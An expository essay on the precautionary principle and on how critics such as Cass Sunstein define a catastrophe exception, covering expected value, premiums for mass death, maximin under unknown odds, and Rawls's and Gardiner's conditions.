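# How critics of the precautionary principle define their exception for catastrophe

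## The precautionary principle and why its critics leave an exception

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for activities that might cause harm but have not been proved to. Under the weak forms, lack of proof is no reason to withhold protection, while the strong forms require an activity to wait until someone shows that it is safe. The idea first appeared in legislation in West Germany in 1976, as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *The Precautionary Principle* (1998). Governments later wrote versions of it into agreements on the North Sea, the ozone layer, the climate and biological diversity, and the Maastricht treaty of 1992 made it a basis of European Union environmental policy.

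Several well-known American scholars reject the principle as a general rule, including the law professors Cass Sunstein and Jonathan Wiener, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, and the risk analyst John Graham. Graham, who then ran regulatory review at the White House, told a conference in 2002 that the US government supported precautionary approaches but considered a universal precautionary principle mythical, "like a unicorn". Sunstein quotes these remarks in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003).

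Most of these critics nevertheless accept extra caution against some catastrophes. A critic's catastrophe exception is the class of harms for which that critic accepts it. Critics word the exception differently, and the wording determines how likely a disaster must be, how well scientists must understand it and how much society may give up to avoid it. A danger with no track record, such as advanced artificial intelligence, can fall inside one critic's exception and outside another's.

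### A weak version and a strong one

The standard example of a weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The governments at Rio agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to put off "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. Even when the threat and the measure meet these conditions, a government that does nothing has not breached Principle 15 if it gives a reason other than scientific doubt.

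The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's compilation shows that ministers from Europe, the United States and Canada had already adopted almost the same sentence at Bergen in 1990, but without the word "cost-effective".

A much stronger version of the principle came from the first European Seas at Risk Conference, held in Copenhagen in 1994. According to the Los Angeles Times' *COPENHAGEN : Save-the-Seas Talks*, a federation of non-governmental organizations sponsored the conference, which brought together environmentalists, scientists, officials and industry representatives from 17 countries. The conference's final declaration was therefore not a treaty. Under that declaration, "even a small amount of doubt" about an activity's safety justifies stopping it when its worst case is serious enough, without evidence of harm and regardless of the cost of stopping.

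Between these two lie many intermediate rules. The law professor Richard Stewart, whose scheme Sunstein adopts, sorts them into four:

- Scientific uncertainty should not preclude regulation of an activity that poses a risk of substantial harm.
- Regulators should add a margin of safety, holding an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted adverse effects.
- Operators of a possibly harmful activity should use the best available technology unless they can show that it poses no appreciable risk.
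- Regulators should prohibit a possibly harmful activity unless its proponents can show that it poses no appreciable risk.

Principle 15 belongs with the first of these rules and the Seas at Risk declaration with the last. Writers define "weak" and "strong" differently, though, so a reader has to check which rule a critic is rejecting. Julian Morris, who edited a collection of essays on the principle in 2000, defined the strong version as "take no action unless you are certain that it will do no harm", which drops even the Seas at Risk requirement that the worst case be serious. His weak version, as *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle* (2022) reproduces it, is that lack of full certainty does not justify *preventing* an action that might be harmful, which runs in the opposite direction from Rio.

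### The paralysis objection

The most influential criticism is Cass Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), an essay in the magazine *Regulation*. Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could oppose the weak version of the principle. He also grants it some practical use, citing in a longer article a 1998 poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure of the problem. He objects to a rule that requires regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. Under that rule, the risk need only meet a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility.

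Sunstein argues that this rule leads to no decision, rather than to bad ones as other critics had argued, because it forbids every option open to the regulator, including doing nothing.

The strong version of the principle appears to require a ban on genetically modified crops, because some people fear that the crops will cause serious ecological damage and large risks to health, and nobody can show that the chance is close to zero. But other people expect genetic modification to produce cheaper and healthier food, with large benefits in poor countries; "golden rice" was the much-discussed case when Sunstein wrote. If they are right, a ban might cause numerous deaths, with a small probability of many more. The strong version then forbids the ban too, because the ban also has a grave worst case and there is some doubt about its safety. Sunstein's argument depends only on there being a plausible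 danger on each side, and he does not argue that the benefits of the crops outweigh their dangers.

He finds the same structure in almost every case he examines, and it arises in three ways. A precaution can remove a benefit, as the crop ban does. It can also push people toward a substitute that has its own dangers, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. Graham and Wiener call such cases risk-risk tradeoffs and built a method for analyzing them. Finally, a precaution costs money, and that expense may itself cause deaths, since poorer people tend to be less healthy.

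Sunstein cites estimates that regulatory spending causes one death for every $7 million to $50 million spent, though he stresses that both the effect and its mechanism are in dispute. He discusses a proposed limit on arsenic in drinking water that would have cost over $200 million a year. At those rates, that spending would cause between four and about 30 deaths a year. The limit might have saved as few as six lives a year, or more than 100. A rule that forbids any plausible risk of death would therefore forbid both adopting the limit and rejecting it. To choose, a regulator needs some view of where in those ranges the truth lies, and the strong version of the principle doesn't provide one.

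Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why so many people still find the principle useful. People feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, trust nature more than technology, and focus on dangers that come easily to mind. They also react to how bad an outcome would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. As a result, they notice one danger and overlook the others, so the principle seems to favor a particular course of action.

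According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Alan Randall defends the principle by replying that the objection rests on two unstated assumptions: that any risk, however slight, triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. Sunstein can partly defend the first assumption, because the environmentalists and scientists who drew up the 1998 Wingspread statement, another well-known strong version, wrote of "threats of harm" without setting a threshold of severity. A threshold also would not resolve the objection to the strong version in the crop case, where people fear grave harm from either choice.

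The second assumption is more important. When one side of a choice involves a catastrophe and the other an ordinary expense, the two do not cancel out, and the charge of paralysis loses most of its force. Sunstein partly concedes this in the 2002 essay. He writes that someone might invoke the principle against global warming on the (controversial) ground that the dangers of warming far exceed those of cutting emissions. He regards this as a sensible reworking of the principle that gives low-probability catastrophes careful attention and weighs the various risks on the facts.

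### From weighing risks to catastrophe

Critics who tell regulators to weigh risks have to say how. They usually start with expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's size multiplied by its probability. For instance, a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980 has an expected loss of $19.80.

Critics who work with expected values cannot dismiss a danger merely because it is improbable, since a large enough harm can offset a very small probability. Sunstein says that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, which is one expected death, deserves extremely serious attention and a lot of money. At one in a billion, he thinks a huge investment makes no sense "unless the harm would be truly catastrophic." The arithmetic supports this exception. A one-in-a-billion chance of 100,000 deaths is one ten-thousandth of an expected death, while the same chance of killing all eight billion people alive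 is eight expected deaths.

Many people want more protection than expected value would justify. Most would choose a sure loss of $20 over a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, although the sure loss is slightly worse on average. They buy insurance for the same reason. Sunstein observes that a government that followed its citizens' judgments would be similarly cautious about unlikely catastrophes, though he denies that this vindicates the strong version of the precautionary principle. Critics still have to decide whether a catastrophe should count for more than its expected value and, if so, by how much.

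A harder difficulty arises when there are no probabilities to multiply. Decision theorists distinguish three states of knowledge:

- Risk: the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them. A roulette player faces risk.
- Uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty: the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. A patient faces uncertainty if an untested drug will either cure or kill and nobody has any basis for the odds.
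- Ignorance: the decision-maker does not know even the kinds of harm that are possible. The engineers who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 had no idea that the ozone layer was at stake.

Expected value works only under risk, where the probabilities are known. For uncertainty, where they are not, some theorists recommend maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 in one scenario and 6 in another, while a second option yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. But if the odds were 99 to 1 in favor of the first scenario, the first option would have an expected value of 6.99 and the second 14.90. Maximin would then give up more than half the available expected value to avoid a trivial shortfall. The rule is plausible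 only where the odds are unavailable and the worst outcome is one that nobody could accept.

In the 2002 essay, Sunstein considers reading the precautionary principle as maximin. He rejects this reading because people invoke the principle under risk as well as under uncertainty, and he says that anyone who means maximin should defend it directly. But regulators cannot weigh options by expected value when the odds of a catastrophe are unknown, and a critic who has also rejected the precautionary principle has so far offered them nothing to use instead.

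### Five conditions for comparing the exceptions

The earliest exception is a brief remark near the start of Sunstein's 2002 essay, before he begins to criticize the principle. He grants that it makes sense to spend resources to prevent "a small chance of complete disaster", and that on reasonable assumptions the spending is worthwhile even if the probability is relatively low. His example is government spending to reduce the risk of terrorist attack. The example doesn't fit the phrase well, since few terrorist attacks would be a complete disaster for a nation, and the same sentence in the 2003 article omits the word "complete". He does not say how small the chance may be, or what happens if nobody can estimate it. He gave fuller statements of the exception in later work.

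The table applies five conditions to the two declarations and Sunstein's remark to show what each one specifies and what it leaves open.

| Condition | Question | Rio, Principle 15 | Seas at Risk | Sunstein, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely must the harm be? | No figure; a "threat" | No figure | "Small" or "relatively low" |
| Knowledge | How well must people understand the danger? | Less than full scientific certainty will do | A small doubt about safety will do | Certainty of harm not needed; unknown odds not addressed |
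| Severity | How bad must the harm be? | Serious, unless irreversible | Worst case "serious enough" | "Complete disaster" |
| Irreversibility | Must the harm be permanent? | No, if it is serious | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Cost of the precaution | What may society pay or give up? | Measures must be cost-effective | No limit | Worth paying "on reasonable assumptions" |

Probability and knowledge are separate conditions because a danger can be improbable but well understood, like the impact of a large asteroid, or so poorly understood that nobody can put a probability on it. An exception limited to dangers with a low but known probability excludes the second kind.

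A harm can also be severe or irreversible without being both. The loss of an obscure beetle is permanent but small, whereas a country can recover from a terrible war. A rule therefore covers far fewer harms if it joins the two conditions with "and" rather than "or". The governments at Rio wrote "serious or irreversible". In 1995 the European chemical industry's association, CEFIC, published its own definition of the principle, which the Danish Environmental Protection Agency reprints. It uses "serious and irreversible", which excludes grave but reparable harms.

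The cost of a precaution includes more than money. For a crop ban, it includes the cheap food that people lose and any new danger that the ban creates. A critic who caps the cost of a precaution therefore also limits how much danger society may accept to escape the catastrophe.

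## Sunstein on catastrophes whose odds can be estimated

Sunstein turned his passing remark about disaster into a rule four years later. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Cornell Law Review, 2006), he argues that regulators should take special precautions against worst-case scenarios when a catastrophe is possible. He calls this the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle and proposes a separate principle for irreversible harm.

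The principle has three versions. The weakest only requires regulators to count an unlikely disaster at its full expected value. A stronger version has society pay a premium above the expected value to avoid mass death. Regulators need at least a rough probability to apply either of these. The strongest version is a form of maximin, for catastrophes whose odds nobody can estimate.

### Expected value

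Sunstein's example is a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people will die, which amounts to 200 expected deaths. To compare those deaths with the cost of a precaution, regulators use the value of a statistical life, the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. They infer it from the money people accept for taking small risks. If workers want an extra $600 a year to take a job with an added one-in-10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them together receive $6 million for one expected death. At that value, Sunstein's 200 expected deaths come to $1.2 billion, and a precaution that removed the danger completely would be worth buying at any lower price.

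Regulators can also calculate the breakeven probability, at which a precaution's cost equals its expected benefit. If each death is valued at $6 million, 200 million deaths are a loss of $1,200 trillion. A $12 billion precaution then breaks even if the chance of disaster is one in 100,000, and a $120 million precaution breaks even at one in ten million. Regulators who don't know the exact probability may still be confident about whether it is above or below the breakeven point.

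Sunstein uses this in a later article, *‘We simply do not know’*, which covers what he calls bounded uncertainty, where regulators know only that a probability lies within a certain range. One of his examples is a risk of between one in 40,000 and one in 20,000 to a population of 10 million. The expected deaths are between 250 and 500, valued at $1.5 billion to $3 billion at the same $6 million per life. A precaution costing $1 billion is therefore justified at any probability in the range, and one costing $4 billion is not justified at any. If the cost falls between $1.5 billion and $3 billion, the calculation doesn't settle whether the precaution is justified.

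None of this is difficult, and Sunstein's reason for making a principle out of it is that people sometimes fail to do the sum.

### Neglect of remote catastrophes

In a companion article, *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein refers to people's "occasional failure" to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, says a likely cause is that people tend to ignore small probabilities and events they have never experienced. This seems to conflict with Sunstein's earlier claim that people focus on how bad an outcome would be and overlook how unlikely it is. Both can be true if people overreact to dangers they can picture and underreact to those they can't.

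Suppose a government can remove either a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people will die or a one-in-ten chance that 2,000 people will die. Each risk amounts to 200 expected deaths, so neither has priority on expected value. Someone who neglects remote catastrophes would deal with the smaller, likelier danger first.

A regulator who does the sum might still make that choice. The regulator might doubt that anyone could know a probability as small as one in a million, but readily believe one in ten. Or the regulator might want the government's money to have a reasonable chance of saving somebody. Spending on the smaller danger has a one-in-ten chance of being needed, while spending on the larger one will almost certainly prove unnecessary.

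### The premium for mass death

Under the stronger version of the principle, regulators would spend more than $1.2 billion to remove the one-in-a-million danger. Sunstein's reason is that 200 million deaths in a single catastrophe do more damage than the same number of separate deaths, because they would destroy institutions on which the survivors depend. He returned to the subject in his 2007 book *Worst-Case Scenarios*. In a 2008 review for the London Review of Books, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron says the book discusses the "social amplification" of large single-event losses, meaning the further harm caused by people's reactions to them.

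A remote danger to 200 million people and a likelier danger to 2,000 can have the same number of expected deaths. Under Sunstein's premium for catastrophe, the danger to 200 million should come first, because losing that many people could destroy a country's institutions, which would survive the loss of 2,000.

Sunstein describes the aversion to risk behind this version as bounded. *‘We simply do not know’* illustrates why it has to be with a choice between two options. Option A offers a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and welfare and a 0.0001 percent chance of a terrible outcome. Option B offers a 60 percent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 percent chance of one just short of terrible. Someone with unlimited aversion to the worst case would have to choose B, because its worst outcome is slightly better. Sunstein presents this as the standard objection to maximin. He thinks the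 objection fails when nobody can assign odds, but he allows that it could succeed when the probabilities are known to be small, even if they are known only as a range.

The "One Per Cent Doctrine" of Dick Cheney, the US vice president at the time of the September 11 attacks, is a real example of a premium with no sensible limit. As Waldron recounts it, the government had to respond to a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaida build a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. That gives the harm 100 times its expected value. Treating Sunstein's one-in-a-million danger the same way would multiply the justified spending by a million, from $1.2 billion to $1,200 trillion, roughly ten times what the whole world produces in a year.

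Sunstein finds some indirect support for a limited aversion in experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people to choose a rule for distributing goods. Most wanted the highest possible average, provided that nobody fell below a decent minimum, rather than a rule that did everything possible for the worst-off. But choosing how to distribute income is very different from choosing how to guard against mass death. The experiments also don't show how large a premium should be, and *‘We simply do not know’* gives no figure either.

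The size matters a great deal because the usual economic reasoning sets no limit on it. Economists generally assume that an extra dollar is worth less to people who already have a lot, and this alone makes a loss twice as large more than twice as bad. One common form of the assumption is that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. The table shows what this form implies for a society facing a 1 percent chance of losing part of its consumption.

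| Share of consumption lost in the disaster | Expected loss | Most that society would pay to remove the danger | Payment as a multiple of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4 |
| 99% | 0.99% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| All but a millionth | 1% | 12.9% | 13 |

The expected loss hardly changes between the last two rows, but the payment nearly triples. The multiple keeps growing as the disaster approaches a total loss.

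Phillips-Robins explains an argument by the economist Martin Weitzman using the example of a 5 percent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by more than five degrees. If the possible values follow a bell curve, there is little chance of more than about six degrees. If they follow a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which extremes are much more common, the chance of more than ten degrees exceeds 1 percent. Scientists do not know which distribution is right. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is that, with a fat enough tail and the usual assumptions about welfare, the expected loss is infinite and society should pay almost its entire income to avoid the danger.

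Phillips-Robins replies that the loss cannot be infinite, since human extinction sets a limit and people do not treat even their own deaths as infinitely bad. But an analyst then has to decide how bad that limit is, and in a case like Weitzman's the choice largely determines how much a government should spend. This is a serious difficulty for the premium version, because Sunstein can reasonably insist that the premium is bounded but has not said where the bound lies.

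### Delay by politicians

In the companion article, Sunstein adds that politicians may delay a precaution without justification when its costs are immediate and its benefits arrive in the distant future. Phillips-Robins similarly writes that voters do not reward a leader for spending money today to prevent a disaster in half a century, so each leader leaves the problem to the next. Countries also have a reason to wait for one another, because a country that pays to prevent a pandemic or slow climate change shares the benefit with everyone else.

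Some delay is justified. The 2003 edition of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to regulatory analysis, lets agencies postpone a decision while they gather missing data, though it warns that waiting also has costs. (The office adopted a new edition in November 2023, discussed in Febrizio, Hay and Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, but reinstated the 2003 text in February 2025.) Sunstein objects to a different kind of delay, in which politicians wait because someone else will bear the consequences, whether or not the politicians expect to learn anything.

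The argument gives a reason to distrust decision-makers, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is worse than its expected value, so it cannot justify a premium for a regulator who has already calculated that value correctly. The argument is also strongest for slow dangers such as climate change. With terrorism, which Sunstein also lists among the applications of his principle, politicians have sometimes overreacted. Waldron recalls that in 2003 the authorities sent soldiers into Grand Central Station because they suspected that al-Qaida was hiding messages in digital photographs, a suspicion that came to nothing.

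### Four qualifications

Sunstein attaches four qualifications to the principle, and they do much to determine what it would require in practice.

Sunstein begins with precautions that have catastrophic side effects, warning that eliminating the worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves. Waldron's example is the invasion of Iraq, which the United States justified as a precaution against the chance that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, and which led to tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths. Phillips-Robins's example is research into novel pathogens, which might provide the means to stop the next pandemic or might start it. If either outcome could kill 200 million people, both sides of the decision carry the same premium, and the regulator has to go back to comparing probabilities.

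His next qualification is cost-effectiveness. If two measures reduce the danger by the same amount, regulators should choose the cheaper one. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration contains a similar condition.

Sunstein also wants regulators to ask whether the target itself is worth the cost. An analyst who tests only for cost-effectiveness takes the target as given and looks for the cheapest way to reach it, so a precaution can pass that test and still cost too much. In *'We simply do not know'* he adds that the first steps against a danger may achieve more per dollar than later ones, which counts against doing everything possible to eliminate a worst case. The expected-value version sets an exact limit on spending, which is $1.2 billion in his example. The premium version raises that limit by an amount he leaves open.

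The remaining qualification concerns distribution. Regulators should consider who bears the costs of a precaution and who would suffer from the catastrophe. Sunstein applies this to climate change in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, where he suggests that greenhouse gas emissions could count as a kind of tort, a wrong for which the emitting countries ought to pay. But he also defends, in a long chapter, the American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, arguing that the United States would pay heavily while much of the benefit went to other countries. Waldron calls Sunstein's treatment of the moral questions "perfunctory or, at best, sporadic".

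Waldron's sharper criticism is of the value of a statistical life itself. A poor person cannot pay $100,000 to avoid a 10 percent chance of dying from cancer, so an analyst who infers the value of life from such choices will conclude that a poor person's life is worth less than $1 million. Under the expected-value version, if the 200 million people in Sunstein's example lived in poor countries and regulators valued their lives at $1 million each, the justified spending would fall from $1.2 billion to $200 million, although the number of expected deaths would be the same. A distributional qualification has to correct for this, but Sunstein is reluctant to give up willingness to pay as the measure.

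### An exception, or ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis compares a measure's expected costs with its expected benefits, usually in money, and so does the expected-value version of Sunstein's principle. In his example, both methods multiply the same numbers to get $1.2 billion. Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle for extreme risks as theoretically unjustified and practically indeterminate, and recommends that agencies start with cost-benefit analysis instead. But in this example, Phillips-Robins and Sunstein would start from the same calculation. Waldron defines precautionary principles as rules that focus on the worst case rather than dealing neutrally with the probabilities of every outcome. By that definition, the expected-value version is not a precautionary principle.

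The expected-value version would still change what governments do, because agencies often leave catastrophes out of their calculations. Phillips-Robins reported in 2022 that some of the climate models behind the US government's estimate of the cost of carbon emissions ignored extreme warming, that no public regulatory assessment had tried to calculate the value of pandemic mitigation, and that the Supreme Court had in some circumstances let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. In these cases the expected-value version would require more caution than agencies now show, but it would do this by applying their ordinary method consistently, not by making an exception to it.

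The premium version is harder to classify. If the premium covers the collapse of institutions and other effects of mass death, a thorough analyst would already have counted those harms. If it reflects aversion to large losses, standard welfare economics allows for that too. The premium adds something new only when the analyst has simply multiplied deaths by $6 million, or when society wants to pay more than a complete accounting would support. Sunstein's argument about institutions supports a premium in the first case but not in the second.

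Expected value also has a weakness as a way to judge catastrophes, because tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes can dominate everything else. Phillips-Robins illustrates this with a series of choices. A 99.999 percent chance of saving a million lives is plainly better than the certainty of saving one, and a slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more lives seems better again. Repeating this step eventually leads the regulator to prefer a policy that will almost certainly achieve nothing, and anyone who rejects that result has to say which step was wrong.

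Phillips-Robins's practical answer is to trust extravagant claims less. It may be plausible that a policy will save ten lives, but an estimate of billions suggests an error in the analysis. On some models, the probability falls so quickly as the claimed benefit grows that the expected benefit shrinks. Agencies should therefore give a plausible argument in words for any calculation that rests on a very small chance of a very large loss. In Sunstein's example, an agency would have to explain why the chance of 200 million deaths is one in a million and not one in a billion, since the lower chance would justify spending only $1.2 million.

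## Sunstein on catastrophes whose odds are unknown

Since 2005 Sunstein has recommended maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, for catastrophes whose odds nobody can estimate. He has since added conditions to the rule, most of them about the cost of the precaution.

### How the rule changed from 2005 to 2024

Sunstein (2005), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, defends cost-benefit analysis but concedes two serious problems with it. It relies on willingness to pay, which reflects people's choices as consumers rather than their considered judgments as citizens. It also requires probabilities, which regulators sometimes don't have. In that case, he writes, they "might do well to follow the maximin principle."

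In *Laws of Fear*, a book from the same year, Sunstein turned this suggestion into the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. The chapter *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005) reserves the principle for "catastrophic risks to which probabilities cannot be assigned" and gives global warming as the example. Sunstein calls maximin "an appealing decision rule whenever uncertainty is present" and thinks it is particularly important for extremely bad outcomes. His statement of the principle sets no limit on cost, although the book recommends close attention to costs and benefits as a separate step.

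The 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* widened the principle to catastrophes with known odds, kept maximin for the rest, and added the four qualifications.

By 2020 Sunstein was much less enthusiastic about the maximin rule. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general because it is likely to reduce well-being. He finds it attractive under four conditions. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already favor eliminating the worst outcome, because that outcome is either fairly likely or bad enough to outweigh its improbability. The other two are fat-tailed distributions and Knightian uncertainty, and he warns that in both the rule is harder to justify if removing the danger would cost a great deal or eliminate very large gains.

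The summary of Sunstein's *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) is even more favorable to maximin, which it says "may be necessary" when officials lack important information and the worst case is "too disastrous to contemplate." Lacking important information is a looser condition than having no probabilities at all, though the summary also stresses that Knightian uncertainty is real.

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (*Behavioural Public Policy*, 2024) is Sunstein's fullest recent statement of his position. He now thinks maximin "makes most sense" when three things are true: one option has a much worse worst case than the other, the possible gains from the two do not differ hugely, and following the rule does not cause extremely significant losses. A regulator must therefore also know roughly what the precaution would give up, whereas in 2005 Sunstein required only a catastrophe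 and unknown odds. He does not regard the matter as settled, and he describes the article's concluding paragraphs as perhaps a "(mildly desperate) request for help" from decision theorists.

### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

Sunstein builds these conditions on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice. Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place in it they would occupy. He thought maximin was an unusual rule that suited this choice because of three features:

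- The choosers cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or are extremely unsure of them.
- They care very little, if at all, about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
- The options they reject have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Rawls said that the three features work best in combination and that maximin is a rule of thumb for special circumstances. When all three are present, choosers who gamble risk ruin and can gain nothing they much want. Sunstein compares this to a "negative freeroll," in which a player can lose but cannot really win.

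The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's three conditions to regulation in 2006. Under his Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle, society should take precautions against the worst case when all three hold. In his example, option A leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew that A would almost certainly pay the $100 might reasonably choose it. But when the odds are unknown and A offers only an extra $50, B looks much wiser.

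Gardiner thought climate change met them. The complexity of the climate system made the size and timing of the damage uncertain, the damage might be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilizing emissions, though large, was manageable for the world economy. He made a similar case for genetically modified crops.

Gardiner also required the threat to be realistic, so that society need not prepare for every disaster someone can imagine. Sunstein finds this puzzling, because regulators who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must know something about its probability. The requirement is easier to understand as a lower limit, with regulators needing grounds for thinking that the chance is more than trivial, even if they can't say how much more. Gardiner's principle therefore would not cover a danger if people had no evidence about its likelihood.

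Judgments about what is realistic can also become outdated. The social theorist Jon Elster used a similar argument about nuclear power in 1983 and dismissed sun, wind and water as "interesting side options." Sunstein asks what probability judgment was implicit in that remark. He thinks both Elster's example and Gardiner's, about modified crops, now look badly out of date, though he still accepts the general form of the argument.

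### Triviality

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under uncertainty, beginning with the one he finds weakest, that the principle is trivial. If people can remove an unknown chance of catastrophe for $1, they obviously should pay, and they hardly need a principle to see that. Rawls's condition about gains seems to restrict maximin to cases almost this easy.

Sunstein largely accepts this. Disputed precautions nearly always have substantial costs, and he finds it implausible that governments could care very little about what they would lose by applying maximin to climate change. Energy prices would almost certainly rise a great deal, which would probably increase unemployment and poverty. Eliminating the worst case for every pandemic risk might require people to stay at home "today, tomorrow and the day after." For maximin to help with such decisions, its defenders have to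 drop the condition about gains and argue that society should follow the rule even when the costs are great, a claim Sunstein calls "not obviously right."

Sunstein and Gardiner disagree partly about how to read the condition. Gardiner compares the cost of cutting emissions with the potential damage from climate change, and relative to that damage the cost may be small, while Sunstein considers the cost by itself and finds it large. Gardiner's reading makes the principle more useful but turns the condition into a comparison of costs with benefits, and Sunstein eventually adopts something close to such a comparison.

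### Infinite risk aversion

Economists including Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi objected to Rawls's use of maximin, mainly on the grounds that only an infinitely risk-averse person would choose the rule. Many economists still accept their objections. Richard Musgrave wrote that people might well accept a lower guaranteed minimum in exchange for a chance of larger gains.

Sunstein answers that using maximin when the odds are unknown does not assume infinite risk aversion. An infinitely risk-averse person would refuse any gamble with even a one-in-a-billion chance of a slightly worse outcome, whatever the prize. Someone who uses maximin only when the odds are unknown could accept that gamble, because its odds are known and they can still follow expected value.

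Sunstein's defense of maximin is weaker under bounded uncertainty. If regulators know that the chance of a terrible outcome is at most one in 2,000, strict maximin could still require them to eliminate the risk at almost any price. His defense therefore depends on regulators sometimes knowing almost nothing about the odds.

### Whether uncertainty exists

Milton Friedman denied that there are any catastrophes whose odds are unknown. Following the statistician Leonard Savage, he held that "we may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event." For example, people who drive because they are afraid of flying reveal something about how likely they think a crash is. An economist can infer probabilities from a regulator's decisions in the same way.

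Sunstein agrees that choices reveal subjective probabilities, meaning degrees of belief, but he denies that these beliefs must have any basis. An observer could infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, yet nobody concludes that the dogs know the odds. In an example he borrows from Elster, a political scientist could be pressed into giving a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would consider acting on the number.

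Sunstein argues that the odds of an event may be unknown because it is novel or unrepeatable, because nobody can foresee how the parts of a system will interact, or because it depends on so many factors that any number would be groundless. He doubts, for instance, that most people could sensibly give a probability that at least 100 million human beings will be alive in 10,000 years, beyond saying that it is above zero and below 100 percent.

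This is a good reply to the claim that people always know the odds, but it is less effective against economists who think regulators should use their best guess anyway. Jack Hirshleifer and John Riley, whom Sunstein quotes in a footnote, accept that nobody knows the objective probabilities and still find it useful to work with degrees of belief. They could add that a regulator who declines to name a probability still has to act as if it were high or low. A regulator who rejects a $12 billion precaution against 200 million deaths on grounds of cost is acting as if the chance were below the breakeven point of one in 100,000, and one who adopts it is acting as if the chance were at least that high.

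### How rare uncertainty is

Sunstein thinks the strongest objection is that regulators seldom face pure uncertainty. They often have records of similar cases, as with food safety and air pollution. Where they can't give a single probability, they can often give a range. Sunstein suggests that they might put the chance of catastrophe from a pandemic or climate change between 2 and 30 percent. He concedes that Gardiner's argument may then apply only in "exotic cases," but replies that such cases do arise and "we are living with some of them."

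Bounded uncertainty can justify a great deal of caution without relying on maximin. If the chance of losing 200 million lives is between 1 and 5 percent, the expected loss is at least $12 trillion, and any precaution that would remove the danger for less than that is worth its cost.

The bottom of the range therefore matters more than its width. Sunstein describes a range from 1 to 99 percent as close to pure uncertainty, but for a catastrophe of this size its lower end supports the same $12 trillion of spending. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* he suggested that the chance of a catastrophic terrorist attack might be above zero but below 5 percent. That range is much narrower but less helpful, because the expected loss could be almost nothing. Regulators need another rule only when they have no useful lower limit.

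### What maximin gives up

To decide whether regulators should use maximin, Sunstein asks how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes and what society loses by avoiding it. He thinks regulators can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities.

Sunstein illustrates when maximin makes sense with a choice between a cautious option, whose best outcome is 10 and worst is −5, and a bold option, whose best outcome is 15 and worst is −6. Someone following maximin takes the cautious option because its worst outcome is better, giving up a possible extra gain of 5 to avoid a possible extra loss of 1. Sunstein says this choice is hardly mandatory if 15 is much better than 10 and the difference between −5 and −6 barely matters, but maximin becomes far more attractive if that difference is a matter of life and death.

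Which option is better depends heavily on the size of the losses. If the bad outcome has the same probability *p* under both options, the cautious option has an expected value of 10 − 15*p* and the bold one 15 − 21*p*. The cautious option is then better only if *p* is above five-sixths, or about 83 percent. If the bold option's worst outcome is death, and the chooser counts it as −1,000 instead of −6, that threshold falls to 0.5 percent. A chooser who has no idea of the odds could reasonably take the bold option in the original case and the cautious one in the revised case.

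Sunstein applies the same reasoning to a new technology that, compared with a ban, might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million a year. Under maximin, regulators would ban it. He thinks they might sensibly follow maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome, and allow it, because they would be risking a minor loss for a chance at an enormous gain.

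He calls this a crude form of cost-benefit analysis. It requires regulators to know roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, since a ranking from best to worst would not distinguish a loss of 6 from a loss of 1,000. They may not always know this. In a pandemic, to use Sunstein's example, it may be hard to compare the catastrophic losses from the disease with the losses from huge spending to control it.

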